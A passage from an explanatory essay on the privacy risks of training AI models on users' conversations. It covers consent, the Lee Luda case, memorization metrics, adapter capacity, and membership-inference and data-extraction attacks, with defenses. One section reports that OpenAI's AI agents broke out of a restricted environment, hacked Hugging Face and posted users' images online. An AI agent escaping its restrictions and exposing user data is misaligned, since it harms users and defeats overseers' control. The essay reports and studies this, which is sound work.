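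#### The companies' reasons

OpenAI says that training on real conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer because it exposes them to real problems. Anthropic gives similar reasons and adds that chats help its systems detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless conversations by mistake. It says that its five-year retention period supports model development and safety work.

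Training on users' conversations can help developers improve an assistant. Ratings and follow-up questions show where it fails its users, and examples written by contractors may miss those failures. According to King and colleagues, developers also want conversations because they have already collected most of the English text they can find on the web, and their own customers' conversations are a new source that competitors can't copy.

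The reasons support using some conversations, but they don't explain why a company needs Tom's phone number or why it should include people who never noticed the setting. Using conversations by default brings in far more data than asking permission would, and the data is probably more varied, since volunteers may differ from other users. But the company knows least about the wishes of the people added this way.

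### Lee Luda

The best-known case about consent to training on private messages involves Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, which the South Korean startup Scatter Lab released in December 2020. Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The apps analyzed the messages and told users things such as how a partner seemed to feel about them.

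Scatter Lab developed its chatbot Luda by reusing 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users, or more than 15,000 per user. Soon after the launch, people noticed that Luda sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. The company suspended Luda in January 2021, about three weeks after the launch, and said it would discard its database and the trained model.

Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to this use of their messages by accepting its apps' privacy policies when they logged in, since the policies listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, rejected this argument because someone who submits messages to learn about a relationship could not reasonably expect the company to build a chatbot from them. The regulator also found that the company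 had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. Some of the users sued, and in 2025 a court in Seoul ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages.

The Scatter Lab case is a warning about phrases such as "improve our services", which are about as broad as "new service development". However, companies today, unlike Scatter Lab, usually name model training explicitly and let users opt out. The training is also closer to the purpose of the original service. A ChatGPT user might expect OpenAI to use her chats to improve ChatGPT, but few people would expect a relationship app to use their messages to build a chatbot that poses as a student.

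Scatter Lab selected about 100 million real messages, roughly 1% of the total, as a database of possible replies for Luda. When someone wrote to Luda, the trained model picked a suitable message from the database, and the software sent it. Luda did not compose its replies one token at a time as ChatGPT does, so its leaks don't show that a model can leak its training data, though many accounts treat Luda as proof of this.

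Luda chose its replies from a database of stored messages. If a message contained someone's address, Luda could send that message word for word even if the model's weights had retained nothing about that person. The leak came from the stored text, so erasing the message would have stopped it. The model that chose the replies was also trained on people's conversations, and its weights may have retained some of them, but the replies users saw aren't enough to tell whether they did.

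### People who were never asked

When someone submitted a KakaoTalk conversation to Science of Love, Scatter Lab also received the messages of a partner or friend who may never have heard of the app. Even a perfectly worded consent form would have covered only the app's user.

Tom is in a similar position, except that, unlike the partner, he wrote none of the messages. He appears in the chat only through Mara's description, which may be wrong or out of date, and he has no opportunity to correct it.

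Mara has probably done nothing unlawful. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, and asking for help with a letter about a brother surely counts as one. The exemption doesn't cover the company, which needs its own legal ground for using Tom's data.

Tom also has rights in principle. The GDPR normally requires a company that gets his data from someone else to tell him, but it makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users can easily argue that the exception applies, since it would otherwise have to search every chat for people to notify. So Tom is unlikely to hear about the training, and unless he does, he can't object to it.

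Suppose Mara tells him, and Tom writes to the company to object. The company then has to find him in its training data. It could search for his phone number, if he supplies it and the filter hasn't already removed it. A search for his full name would miss a message that says only "my brother Tom". The company has also detached the chat from Mara's account to protect her identity, so giving her name may not help the company find it.

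California law gives Tom even less, because its right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the company collected Tom's information from Mara.

Tom has no control over the settings either, because they all belong to Mara. If she opts out, uses a temporary chat or deletes the conversation, that protects Tom too. But if she gives the finished letter a thumbs up, that chat can be used for training even though she opted out.

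Companies could reduce the problem without asking everyone a user mentions for consent, by leaving information about identifiable people other than the user out of the training data, whatever the user has agreed to. Anthropic takes a small step in this direction by not training on the raw content of services that a user connects to Claude, such as Google Drive. A letter from Tom stored in Mara's Google Drive is therefore left out, but Anthropic may train on it if she copies it into the chat.

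### Transcripts kept for training can leak

A company that trains on a conversation has to keep the text at least until training ends, and often keeps it much longer. During that time the text can leak in ordinary ways, whether or not the model memorizes it.

Other people can see users' conversations through human review and sharing features. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reading chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they obtained. Search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through one such feature, until OpenAI removed it after a public backlash.

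Courts can also require companies to keep transcripts longer. In 2025, during the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In its public response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI cited the legal exception to its 30-day deletion schedule. That exception applied for some months, and users who had deleted chats could do nothing about it.

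#### The ChatGPT images of September 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. The agents had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI identified 53 instances in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so people could not find them by browsing those sites, but anyone with a link could presumably open it.

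OpenAI found the images during a review that began after its agents broke out of a restricted environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time of the disclosure, the hosting companies had taken down most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to remove the rest. According to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people.

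According to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, OpenAI had stored the images on its servers for training, and its agents apparently copied them from that training data. Nothing in these reports suggests that the images came out of a model's weights. That kind of leak, in which a model memorizes an image and generates it again, has different remedies. OpenAI could have prevented this leak by keeping the files where its agents couldn't reach them.

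The incident still resulted from training, because OpenAI kept the images for that purpose. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the users "had agreed" to training, while Mills writes that their data was eligible because they had not opted out. Mills's description is more accurate, because ChatGPT's training setting is on by default. Some of those users may have known about the setting and left it on, but others may never have seen it.

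People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company's removal of names and contact details before training may miss some identifying information. A face in a photograph can identify someone without a name attached, and that person may be a friend or child who has never used ChatGPT. If removing names also breaks the link between an image and the account it came from, OpenAI may be unable to tell the user that her picture was online.

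## How much of a conversation the weights retain

Training on Mara's message leaves stored copies and also changes the model's weights, but much of that change may have nothing to do with Tom. From her letter, a model can learn that lithium is a medicine, or that people going abroad ask friends to look in on relatives. Researchers call this generalization, and the model could learn the same things from thousands of other texts. They call it memorization when a model retains information specific to particular training examples, such as the fact that Tom takes lithium.

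Memorization also differs from extraction, which means getting the information back out. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. If a stranger asks for Tom's number and the model gives a wrong one, the weights may still hold the right one.

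### Definitions of memorization

Under the strictest definition, a model has memorized a passage only if it reproduces the passage word for word, usually after a prompt containing the text that came before it. Cooper gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. That minimum works for novels but badly for privacy, since "my brother Tom takes lithium" is five words long and a phone number is shorter still.

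Approximate definitions also count close copies and paraphrases. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) used plagiarism-detection software that looks for exact copies, rewording and summaries. Such a test could catch "Tom is on lithium", which harms Tom as much as Mara's original sentence does. But a looser match like this one is more likely to arise by chance, since many people called Tom take lithium.

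Counterfactual memorization deals with chance by comparing models trained with a text to models trained without it:

memorization of a text = average loss without it − average loss with it

Suppose that after "my brother Tom takes", models trained without Mara's chat give "lithium" a probability of one in ten thousand, and models trained with it give one in a hundred. Her chat lowers the loss on that word from 9.2 to 4.6, a difference of 4.6. On the sentence "lithium treats bipolar disorder", both groups have the same loss, so the difference is zero. This comparison is the cleanest way to separate what a model learned about Tom from what it learned about medicine, but it requires training many models.

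Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, trained ten models in each of four languages on medical sentences. Most sentences had memorization scores close to zero, but 5–8% of those in English and Italian showed measurable memorization. The models were small and old, and their task was to sort texts by length, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots. Still, the uneven scores are a reason for caution about low averages, which can hide a few texts that a model has memorized strongly.

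An older test is cheaper. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues planted an invented secret, such as a random number, in the training data. After training, they compared the probability that the model gave to the secret with the probabilities of all the other numbers that could have stood in its place. The secret's rank in that list determines its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

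A phone number with seven unknown digits has ten million possibilities. The real number has an exposure of 23.3 bits, the maximum, if it ranks first among them, 13.3 if it ranks thousandth, and 1 if it ranks in the middle, where an unmemorized number would fall on average. General knowledge doesn't help guess a random number, so high exposure is strong evidence of memorization. But the test requires a known list of alternatives, which doesn't exist for most of what people type into a chatbot.

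### Counting what a model stores

Exposure covers one secret at a time. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, asked how much a whole model can hold. Their measure relies on the fact that a good prediction makes a text easier to compress. If a model gives a text the probability p, a compression program that uses the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store the text. Seven random digits take 23.3 bits when the model gives each one a probability of one in ten, and about 0.1 bits when it gives each one 0.99. The saving, compared with what general knowledge alone would achieve, is the amount memorized:

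memorized bits = bits needed with general knowledge alone − bits needed with the trained model

The first term is hard to measure with ordinary sentences, because a model can save bits by learning English as well as by storing the sentence. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no grammar or facts to learn, and learning one doesn't help a model predict another, so every bit saved must come from memorization.

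The 2026 conference version of *How much can language models memorize?* puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes of random data.

Once the training data exceeds a model's capacity, the total amount the model stores stops growing, so it retains less of each text as more are added. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) observed this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using a rank-16 adapter on a very small model. When trained on 2,048 random strings, the adapter stored about 620,000 bits, or 43% of their content. With four times as many strings, it stored 653,000 bits, or 11%.

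Ordinary text contains patterns as well as details. Morris and colleagues found that when a model trains on such text, memorization falls after the model's capacity fills up, as it begins to generalize. This is plausibly because learning a pattern lowers the loss on many texts at once, which uses limited capacity better than storing one person's details. Adding other people's chats to a training set should therefore tend to protect Mara's, but only on average.

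### Room in a personal adapter

A personal adapter has far more capacity than one conversation needs. Take Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. Each layer has four attention matrices, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another. Two of them measure 3,584 by 3,584 and two measure 3,584 by 512. A LoRA adapter needs r × (d + k) parameters for each matrix, so a rank-16 adapter on all of them has:

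16 × (2 × 7,168 + 2 × 4,096) × 28 ≈ 10.1 million parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold 36 million bits, or about 4.5 megabytes. A long conversation of 60,000 tokens takes up roughly 240 kilobytes as plain text, at four characters per token, so the adapter has room for about 19 of them. It could hold more than that, because much of any conversation is predictable. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that typical training text carries about one bit of information per token. At that rate, the conversation contains about 60,000 bits, and the adapter could hold about 600 of that length.

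However, the 3.6 figure comes from full models trained from scratch, whereas an adapter has to work through a large frozen model. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to adapters and measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a model with 2.2 million parameters. Adapters confined to the attention matrices, like the one in this example, stored the fewest bits per parameter. The table shows what each rate gives for the example's 10.1 million parameters.

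| Where the rate comes from | Bits per parameter | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full models trained from scratch (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 4.5 MB |
| Attention adapter on the 2.2-million-parameter model (Tan and colleagues) | 2.03 | 2.6 MB |
| Attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B (Tan and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.7 MB |

The lowest rate comes from a fairly short training run, and the same kind of adapter stored nothing measurable at a different learning rate. None of these experiments tested a seven-billion-parameter model. But even 0.7 megabytes is almost three times the size of the conversation's plain text and about 90 times its estimated information content, so a lack of space is unlikely to protect Tom.

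A model can have enough capacity to store data and still fail to recall it exactly. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a phone book of names and numbers. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 16, an adapter for Qwen3-8B reproduced 84.8% of the numbers exactly, while one for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 37.8%. The failure usually comes from a single token that is hard to learn. A model that always picks the most likely token is certain to pick the right one only when that token's probability is above 0.5. A digit below that level can come out wrong even when the average loss is low, and the error then becomes part of the input for the digits after it.

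When Xu and colleagues focused training on tokens still below the threshold, the Llama adapter's score rose to 70.7%, so the training method can matter as much as the adapter's size. Partial recall is also a privacy problem. Even though no one could call Tom using a copy of his phone number with one wrong digit, that copy would still reveal most of the number.

Wang and Li's results are more reassuring. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, in some runs repeating each paper twenty times. After full fine-tuning with that much repetition, more than half the generated samples paraphrased the training data. With LoRA, almost none did. But they started each sample from only a start-of-text marker, so they measured how often training data appears without being requested. Xu and colleagues gave the model a name and asked for the number, which is closer to how Mara would use her adapter.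 An adapter could reveal little training data in one test and much more in the other.

### What raises and lowers retention

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) identifies repetition as one of the strongest influences on memorization. To measure its effect, Tan and colleagues planted eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the training data for a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the adapter for three epochs, or full passes through the data, so each example was used three times.

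| Appearances in the data | Times seen over three epochs | Average bits stored | Rough chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column converts the missing bits into a probability, assuming the adapter stored every identifier equally well. The first few repetitions make a very large difference, but after three the adapter has stored only part of a number, which is still practically impossible to guess.

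A long random string contains more information to memorize than a common phrase, but a model needs more repetitions to learn it completely. After each string had appeared four times, Tan and colleagues' adapter retained 82% of the information in two-digit codes and 72% in the eight-digit identifiers.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied the same influences in the first long training run. They trained models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted texts such as invented biographies and chat dialogues up to 256 times. The larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions. For the same number of insertions, memorization was weaker in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, where the inserted texts made up a fifth as large a share of the training data.

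Memorization also depended on when the model saw the texts. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them, but a model that saw them only during the last quarter memorized more than one that saw them throughout. Later training gradually overwrites details that don't come up again. Companies fine-tune on conversations after the long first run, so users' details are more likely to stay in the weights.

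Rewording a text doesn't prevent a model from memorizing its details. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models still memorized the details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model recalled details from a name alone more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. Dennis and colleagues' adapter pipeline relies on the same effect.

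An adapter's rank and placement also affect how much it retains. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that capacity grows with rank but remains finite, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that each increase in rank adds less memorization than the one before. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored at least 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size. Thinking Machines Lab recommends including the feed-forward layers because the model then learns its task better, but this also gives the adapter more capacity to store private details.

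### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning should store much less of a conversation than fine-tuning on its text, because fine-tuning teaches the model something from every token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that common reinforcement learning methods teach a model about one bit per scored reply, since the only new information is whether the reply did well.

Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with fine-tuning and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some questions were about planted secrets that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none. Even when a secret appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 answers to each question were right, so GRPO had almost no correct answers to reward.

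GRPO did store some answers that the model already tended to produce. On three-digit addition, both methods reached about the same accuracy, but fine-tuning left roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO left 57. Mara's letter resembles the addition problems in that the model already tends to produce Tom's number. Her request contains it, so the model's replies will too, and training can reward them. The effect is probably small, because the model can copy the number from her request. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether such copied details stay in the weights. Even for ordinary fine-tuning, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes the risk from personal details that appear only in the input as largely unexplored.

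Reinforcement learning can also store things that no user said. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements that six open models made while reasoning their way to correct answers. Because the final answer earned a reward, training reinforced the reasoning too. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose the rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before, while the rise was 0.17 points for false statements on questions outside the training set. The effect was just as strong for statements the model had retracted during its reasoning. The questions concerned trivia and short stories, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But if a model reasoned from the word "lithium" that Tom had recently been in the hospital, and the letter then earned a high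 score, training could strengthen a claim about Tom that Mara never made.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers have found little evidence that models memorize the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that text memorized during earlier fine-tuning usually remains afterward. If the company fine-tunes on Mara's words first, reinforcement learning probably won't remove them.

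### One remark in a crowd, or in an adapter

Suppose Mara's sentence about Tom appears once in the first long training run of a model with eight billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which at one bit per token is about 500 times that capacity. The model can't store the particulars of most of its training data, so it is unlikely to retain a remark that appears only once.

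By contrast, a personal adapter has between 90 and 600 times the room that a long conversation needs, by the estimates above, and it stores no other users' chats. If the dialogues include Tom's phone number, Dennis and colleagues' method would train the adapter on it hundreds of times. Tan and colleagues' adapter stored 90% of an eight-digit identifier after 48 repetitions.

Fine-tuning a shared model on pooled chats falls between these extremes. The set of chats is much smaller than the data for the first run, it comes late in training, and the company may train on it more than once. If Mara asks for help with twenty different letters over a year and puts Tom's number in each, a filter that removes duplicate texts will keep all twenty, and the model will train on the number at least twenty times.

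## Recovering conversations from a trained model

Even if a shared model's weights hold Tom's phone number, a stranger still has to extract it. How hard that is depends on how much of the model the stranger can see and how much they already know about Tom.

### What an attacker can see

Someone who uses a chatbot's website sees only the text of its replies, but they can learn something about the model's probabilities by asking many times. If the model produces Tom's number in one reply out of a thousand, an attacker who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. But other replies may contain wrong numbers, and the attacker can't tell which number is right unless it comes up more often than the rest.

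Developers who use a model through a programming interface (API) sometimes get token probabilities as well as text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack on a version of Google's Gemini through an API that returned the 20 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. An attacker who can get the probability of any token can score a guess without waiting for the model to produce it.

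An attacker with the weights can do much more, such as compute the loss on any text, examine gradients, or train the model further. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. For a closed model, normally only the company's engineers and anyone who steals the weights have access to them. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, which gives them some of the same abilities without access to the weights.

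A stranger can't query Mara's personal adapter, but someone who copies the file has its weights. If the company built the adapter on an open model, that person can also download the original model, which wasn't trained on her data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacks on fine-tuning data often assume the attacker has both the original and the fine-tuned model.

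In membership inference, an attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In untargeted extraction, the attacker collects whatever training data the model can be made to produce, no matter whose it is. In targeted reconstruction, the attacker looks for an unknown detail about a particular person, such as a diagnosis.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

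Membership inference can harm people even though it reveals no new text. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on messages from its psychiatric patients, anyone who can show that a person's message was in the training data has shown that the person was a patient.

The simplest test computes the model's loss on the text, since training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. But a common sentence has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. An attacker who also has the original model can correct for this:

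membership score = loss before fine-tuning − loss after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning lowers the average loss on Mara's message from 3.0 to 2.4, the message scores 0.6. A stock greeting that goes from 1.0 to 0.9 scores only 0.1, despite its lower loss. This comparison resembles counterfactual memorization but needs only two models, both of which may be public. It is less exact, because training on similar messages can also lower the loss on a message.

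In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried fifteen membership tests on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Ten already existed, and the team made the other five by adding a comparison with the original model to existing tests. They fine-tuned three open models on news articles, medical exam questions and chatbot conversations, making three passes through 8,000 to 10,000 examples. For each kind of text, they tried to tell 512 training examples from 512 other texts.

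The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. On Llama 2, which had seven billion parameters and was the largest of the three models, the best test reached 0.775 on the medical questions, 0.765 on the news and 0.721 on the conversations. The best scores without the original model for comparison were 0.689, 0.735 and 0.687. Loss alone scored only 0.530 on the conversations.

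The best test used only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. In Mara's message, those would probably include the digits of Tom's number. An attacker can easily get the original model, because a LoRA adapter doesn't work without it and people who publish an adapter usually name that model.

A test with an AUC of 0.721 gives weak evidence about any single message, since it ranks a random pair wrongly more than a quarter of the time. But an attacker may have more than one message, and Du and colleagues report that combining weak signals from many sentences in a document can reliably show whether a model trained on it. By the same logic, twenty of Mara's letters would give much better evidence than one.

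More training also helps the attacker. When Ran and colleagues extended training to ten passes, the best AUC approached 1. Dennis and colleagues' adapter pipeline makes eight passes over dozens of dialogues about each fact, so its adapters would probably be easy to test.

Membership inference works much less well on data from the first long training run. In careful tests, according to Du and colleagues, existing attacks did no better than guessing. Some early studies reported success, but they compared old texts with newer ones, which differ in ways unrelated to training. Fine-tuning data is more exposed because there is less of it and developers often repeat it. According to the survey, attackers can also detect the pairs of preferred and rejected replies used in direct preference optimization. If Mara preferred the second draft of her letter, an attacker could detect that pair too.

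#### Which defenses worked

Ran and colleagues also tried several ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 that might protect the data. The table shows the AUC of the best attack against each.

| Defense | News | Conversations | Medical questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | – |
| Weight decay (penalizing large weights) | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | Almost none |
| 95% dropout (randomly switching off most of the adapter at each step) | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 | Very small |
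| No adapters on two kinds of feed-forward matrix | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | Somewhat worse on medical questions |
| Differential privacy, weakest setting tried | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 | Worse predictions; training took 7 to 31 times as long |

Heavy dropout looks like the best tradeoff, since it removed about half of the attack's advantage over guessing on the conversations and barely affected the model's predictions. Leaving out the two kinds of feed-forward matrix helped about as much, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that adapters on those layers store more. Only differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights, brought the attacks close to guessing, but Ran and colleagues consider its drawbacks too great for practical use.

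All these attacks used the weights. The same tests wouldn't work on closed services such as OpenAI's API, which don't report the loss on text the user supplies. Outsiders therefore can't attack the chats in ChatGPT's training data this way, but an insider or a thief with the weights could.

### Collecting whatever the model produces

An untargeted attacker makes the model generate a large amount of text, then tries to identify which parts came from its training data. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this attack to a bot that makes bookings. As a user talks, the bot keeps a short structured record of the request, such as the restaurant, time, number of people and phone number. It learns to write this record from the conversation and uses it to search a database and reply.

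The team built their bot by training a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 on 8,438 dialogues about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar subjects. To attack it, they gave it only the words "Belief State:", which mark the start of a record, with no conversation before them. They generated 10,000 samples with each of several methods, removed duplicates and ranked the results by the model's average loss. Among the 100 top-ranked records, up to 67% of the individual values and up to 26% of the complete records appeared in the training data.

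Ranking by loss favors text that the bot produces easily in any setting, such as the name of a popular restaurant. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised another score:

extraction score = loss on the text after the prompt ÷ loss on the text alone

A low score means the prompt makes the text much easier to predict, which suggests that the bot learned the two together. Ranking by this score raised precision to 76% for single values and 42% for whole records.

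The team got better results by giving the bot the beginning of a real record, as if the attacker knew part of someone's travel plans, and having it fill in the rest. In the best cases, all the values among the top 100 results were in the training data, and more than 70% of the records were correct.

The 100% figure overstates the privacy risk because a value counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even in someone else's booking, and many values were restaurant names that anyone could look up. Whole records are a better measure of the risk because they link details together. But the correct records that the team found without context were short, typically with two or three details. A record of two people taking a train on a Friday could easily match a real booking by chance. Without a comparison to a bot that had never seen the dialogues, it's hard to say how many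 matches were lucky guesses.

As the attacker gave the bot more of a record, precision for whole records at first fell, and it recovered only after the attacker knew more than six details. This was probably because longer records contained details that appeared less often in the training data. Each turn of a dialogue was a separate training example with an updated copy of the record, so a detail from the first of ten turns could appear in ten examples, while one from the last turn appeared once.

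The users' own messages were safer. Training used them only as input and computed the loss on the record and the bot's response, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't extract them. They infer this from how the training works, not from a failed attempt to extract the messages.

Facts from those messages still came out because the bot had learned to write them in its records. A finished letter that repeats Tom's number could expose it in the same way.

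Zhang and colleagues suggest two remedies but don't test them. Developers could train on each dialogue as a whole, so that a detail enters the record only once. They could also randomly swap the names and numbers in both the conversation and the record. The bot would then have to copy these details from the current conversation, since memorizing them wouldn't help.

### Reconstructing one person's details

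Furukawa and Oprea studied a case closer to Mara's, in which people ask an assistant to write letters containing personal information. They started with real medical and legal questions from Reddit. A large model extended each one into a conversation in which an invented person asked for something that required personal details, such as an email to a doctor or a court filing. Each invented person appeared in about two and a half conversations on average.

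The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations and attacked the version saved after five passes through the data. They computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, so they made sure the personal details appeared there.

The attacker always knew the person's name and could see the model's probabilities. In the hardest setting, the attacker had nothing else. In other settings, the attacker also had the person's age and background, a few keywords about their symptoms or legal dispute, or a summary of up to two sentences. The best-informed attacker had the original conversation with the personal details removed.

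The attack gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The date of birth of" followed by the name and "is". A search program then collects possible endings. Ordinary search methods drop an answer early if its first tokens look unlikely, so Furukawa and Oprea wrote one that keeps more of these candidates until they are complete. For dates and cities, it then compares two probabilities:

reconstruction score = ln p(answer after a prompt about the person) − ln p(answer after a generic prompt)

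Suppose an attacker wants to know which drug Tom takes. After a prompt about Tom, the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 5% and "lithium" 1%. After a prompt that mentions only "the patient", ibuprofen is still at 5%, but lithium drops to 0.1%. Each drug's score is the log of its first probability minus the log of its second. Ibuprofen scores 0 because Tom's name makes no difference to it. Lithium scores ln 0.01 − ln 0.001, or about 2.3, so it moves to the top of the list. The program skipped this comparison for email addresses, which often depend on the person's name, so a generic prompt gives little information about them.

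The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 5 or top 50 guesses for the medical conversations. The first column of figures gives the model's results before fine-tuning, when it could only guess.

| Detail | Before fine-tuning, name only, top 50 | Name only, top 5 | Name only, top 50 | Redacted conversation, top 5 | Redacted conversation, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
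| City | 11.1% | 2.5% | 15.7% | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 19.9% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the attacker's success at recovering email addresses when the attacker knew only the person's name. The increase for cities was smaller because the original model could already guess common ones. The test left out New York and Los Angeles, which the model named for almost everyone. In the legal conversations, an attack using only a name recovered the right city in 36% of cases, compared with 30% for the original model.

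Dates of birth were much harder to recover. Given only a name, the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, about as often as fifty random guesses among all the dates in sixty years. Furukawa and Oprea didn't try to recover phone numbers. Tom's number is probably more like a date of birth than an email address, because his name doesn't help an attacker guess it.

Fifty guesses are more useful for some details than for others. Someone with fifty possible email addresses can write to all of them, but they learn almost nothing about Tom from a list of fifty possible illnesses.

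Knowing the conversations' general style sometimes helped about as much as knowing one person's case. When the attacker used a prompt in the style of the medical data but about an ordinary headache, the right city was in the top 50 about 22% of the time, close to the result with the redacted conversation. An attacker might learn that style just by using the service.

The search method also made a large difference. Given only a name, the best standard method found 8.6% of the medical cities, while the new one found 15.7%. A company that tries one attack and finds little shouldn't assume a better attack would also find little.

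#### Model size

Larger models leaked more in this experiment. With a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses that ranked in the top five by 0.6 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points for 7 billion and 13.8 points for 14 billion.

Ran and colleagues found instead that membership inference became easier as models grew to about a billion parameters, and harder beyond that. But they kept the number of trained parameters roughly constant by using smaller ranks for larger models, whereas Furukawa and Oprea trained every weight. The two attacks also measure different things. Neither result is strong evidence about production models, which are probably far larger.

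Furukawa and Oprea tested one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by fine-tuning it on their medical conversations through Google's API. Using only a name and the 20 probabilities the API returned for each token, they found 13.2% of the email addresses among their top 50 guesses, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning. For cities, the figure rose from 2.9% to 8.1%. An attacker therefore doesn't need the weights to recover some fine-tuning data from a commercial model. But the researchers supplied that data, so the test doesn't show whether Google's own models reveal users' chats.

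#### How closely this matches Mara's letter

The experiment may overstate the risk from a letter like Mara's. In the sample conversation that Furukawa and Oprea publish, the user asks the assistant to include a date of birth, phone number and email address but never types them, and the reply supplies them anyway. Training has to store these details in the weights because the model can't copy them from the conversation, whereas it could copy Tom's number from Mara's request.

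The attacker also needs to know whom to ask about. Mara's message says "my brother Tom", and thousands of people have a brother called Tom. His number would be easier to recover if the letter also contained his surname or Mara's full name.

In the experiment, the attacker may already know the medical problem, and the contact details are the secret. Someone trying to learn about Tom's health would instead start with his name and look for the illness. The same scoring method could rank possible illnesses, but Furukawa and Oprea didn't test that.

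The team tested a filter that replaces personal details with placeholders before training. It caught every email address and 99% of phone numbers, but missed 38% of locations. It also masked many things that weren't personal, such as quantities of medicine that it mistook for dates. The model learned to use the placeholders itself, and they appeared in its replies for more than a third of the medical tasks that needed personal details. A filter like this would very likely catch Tom's phone number, but the team didn't measure how well it catches diagnoses like his.

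### Fine-tuning that revives old data

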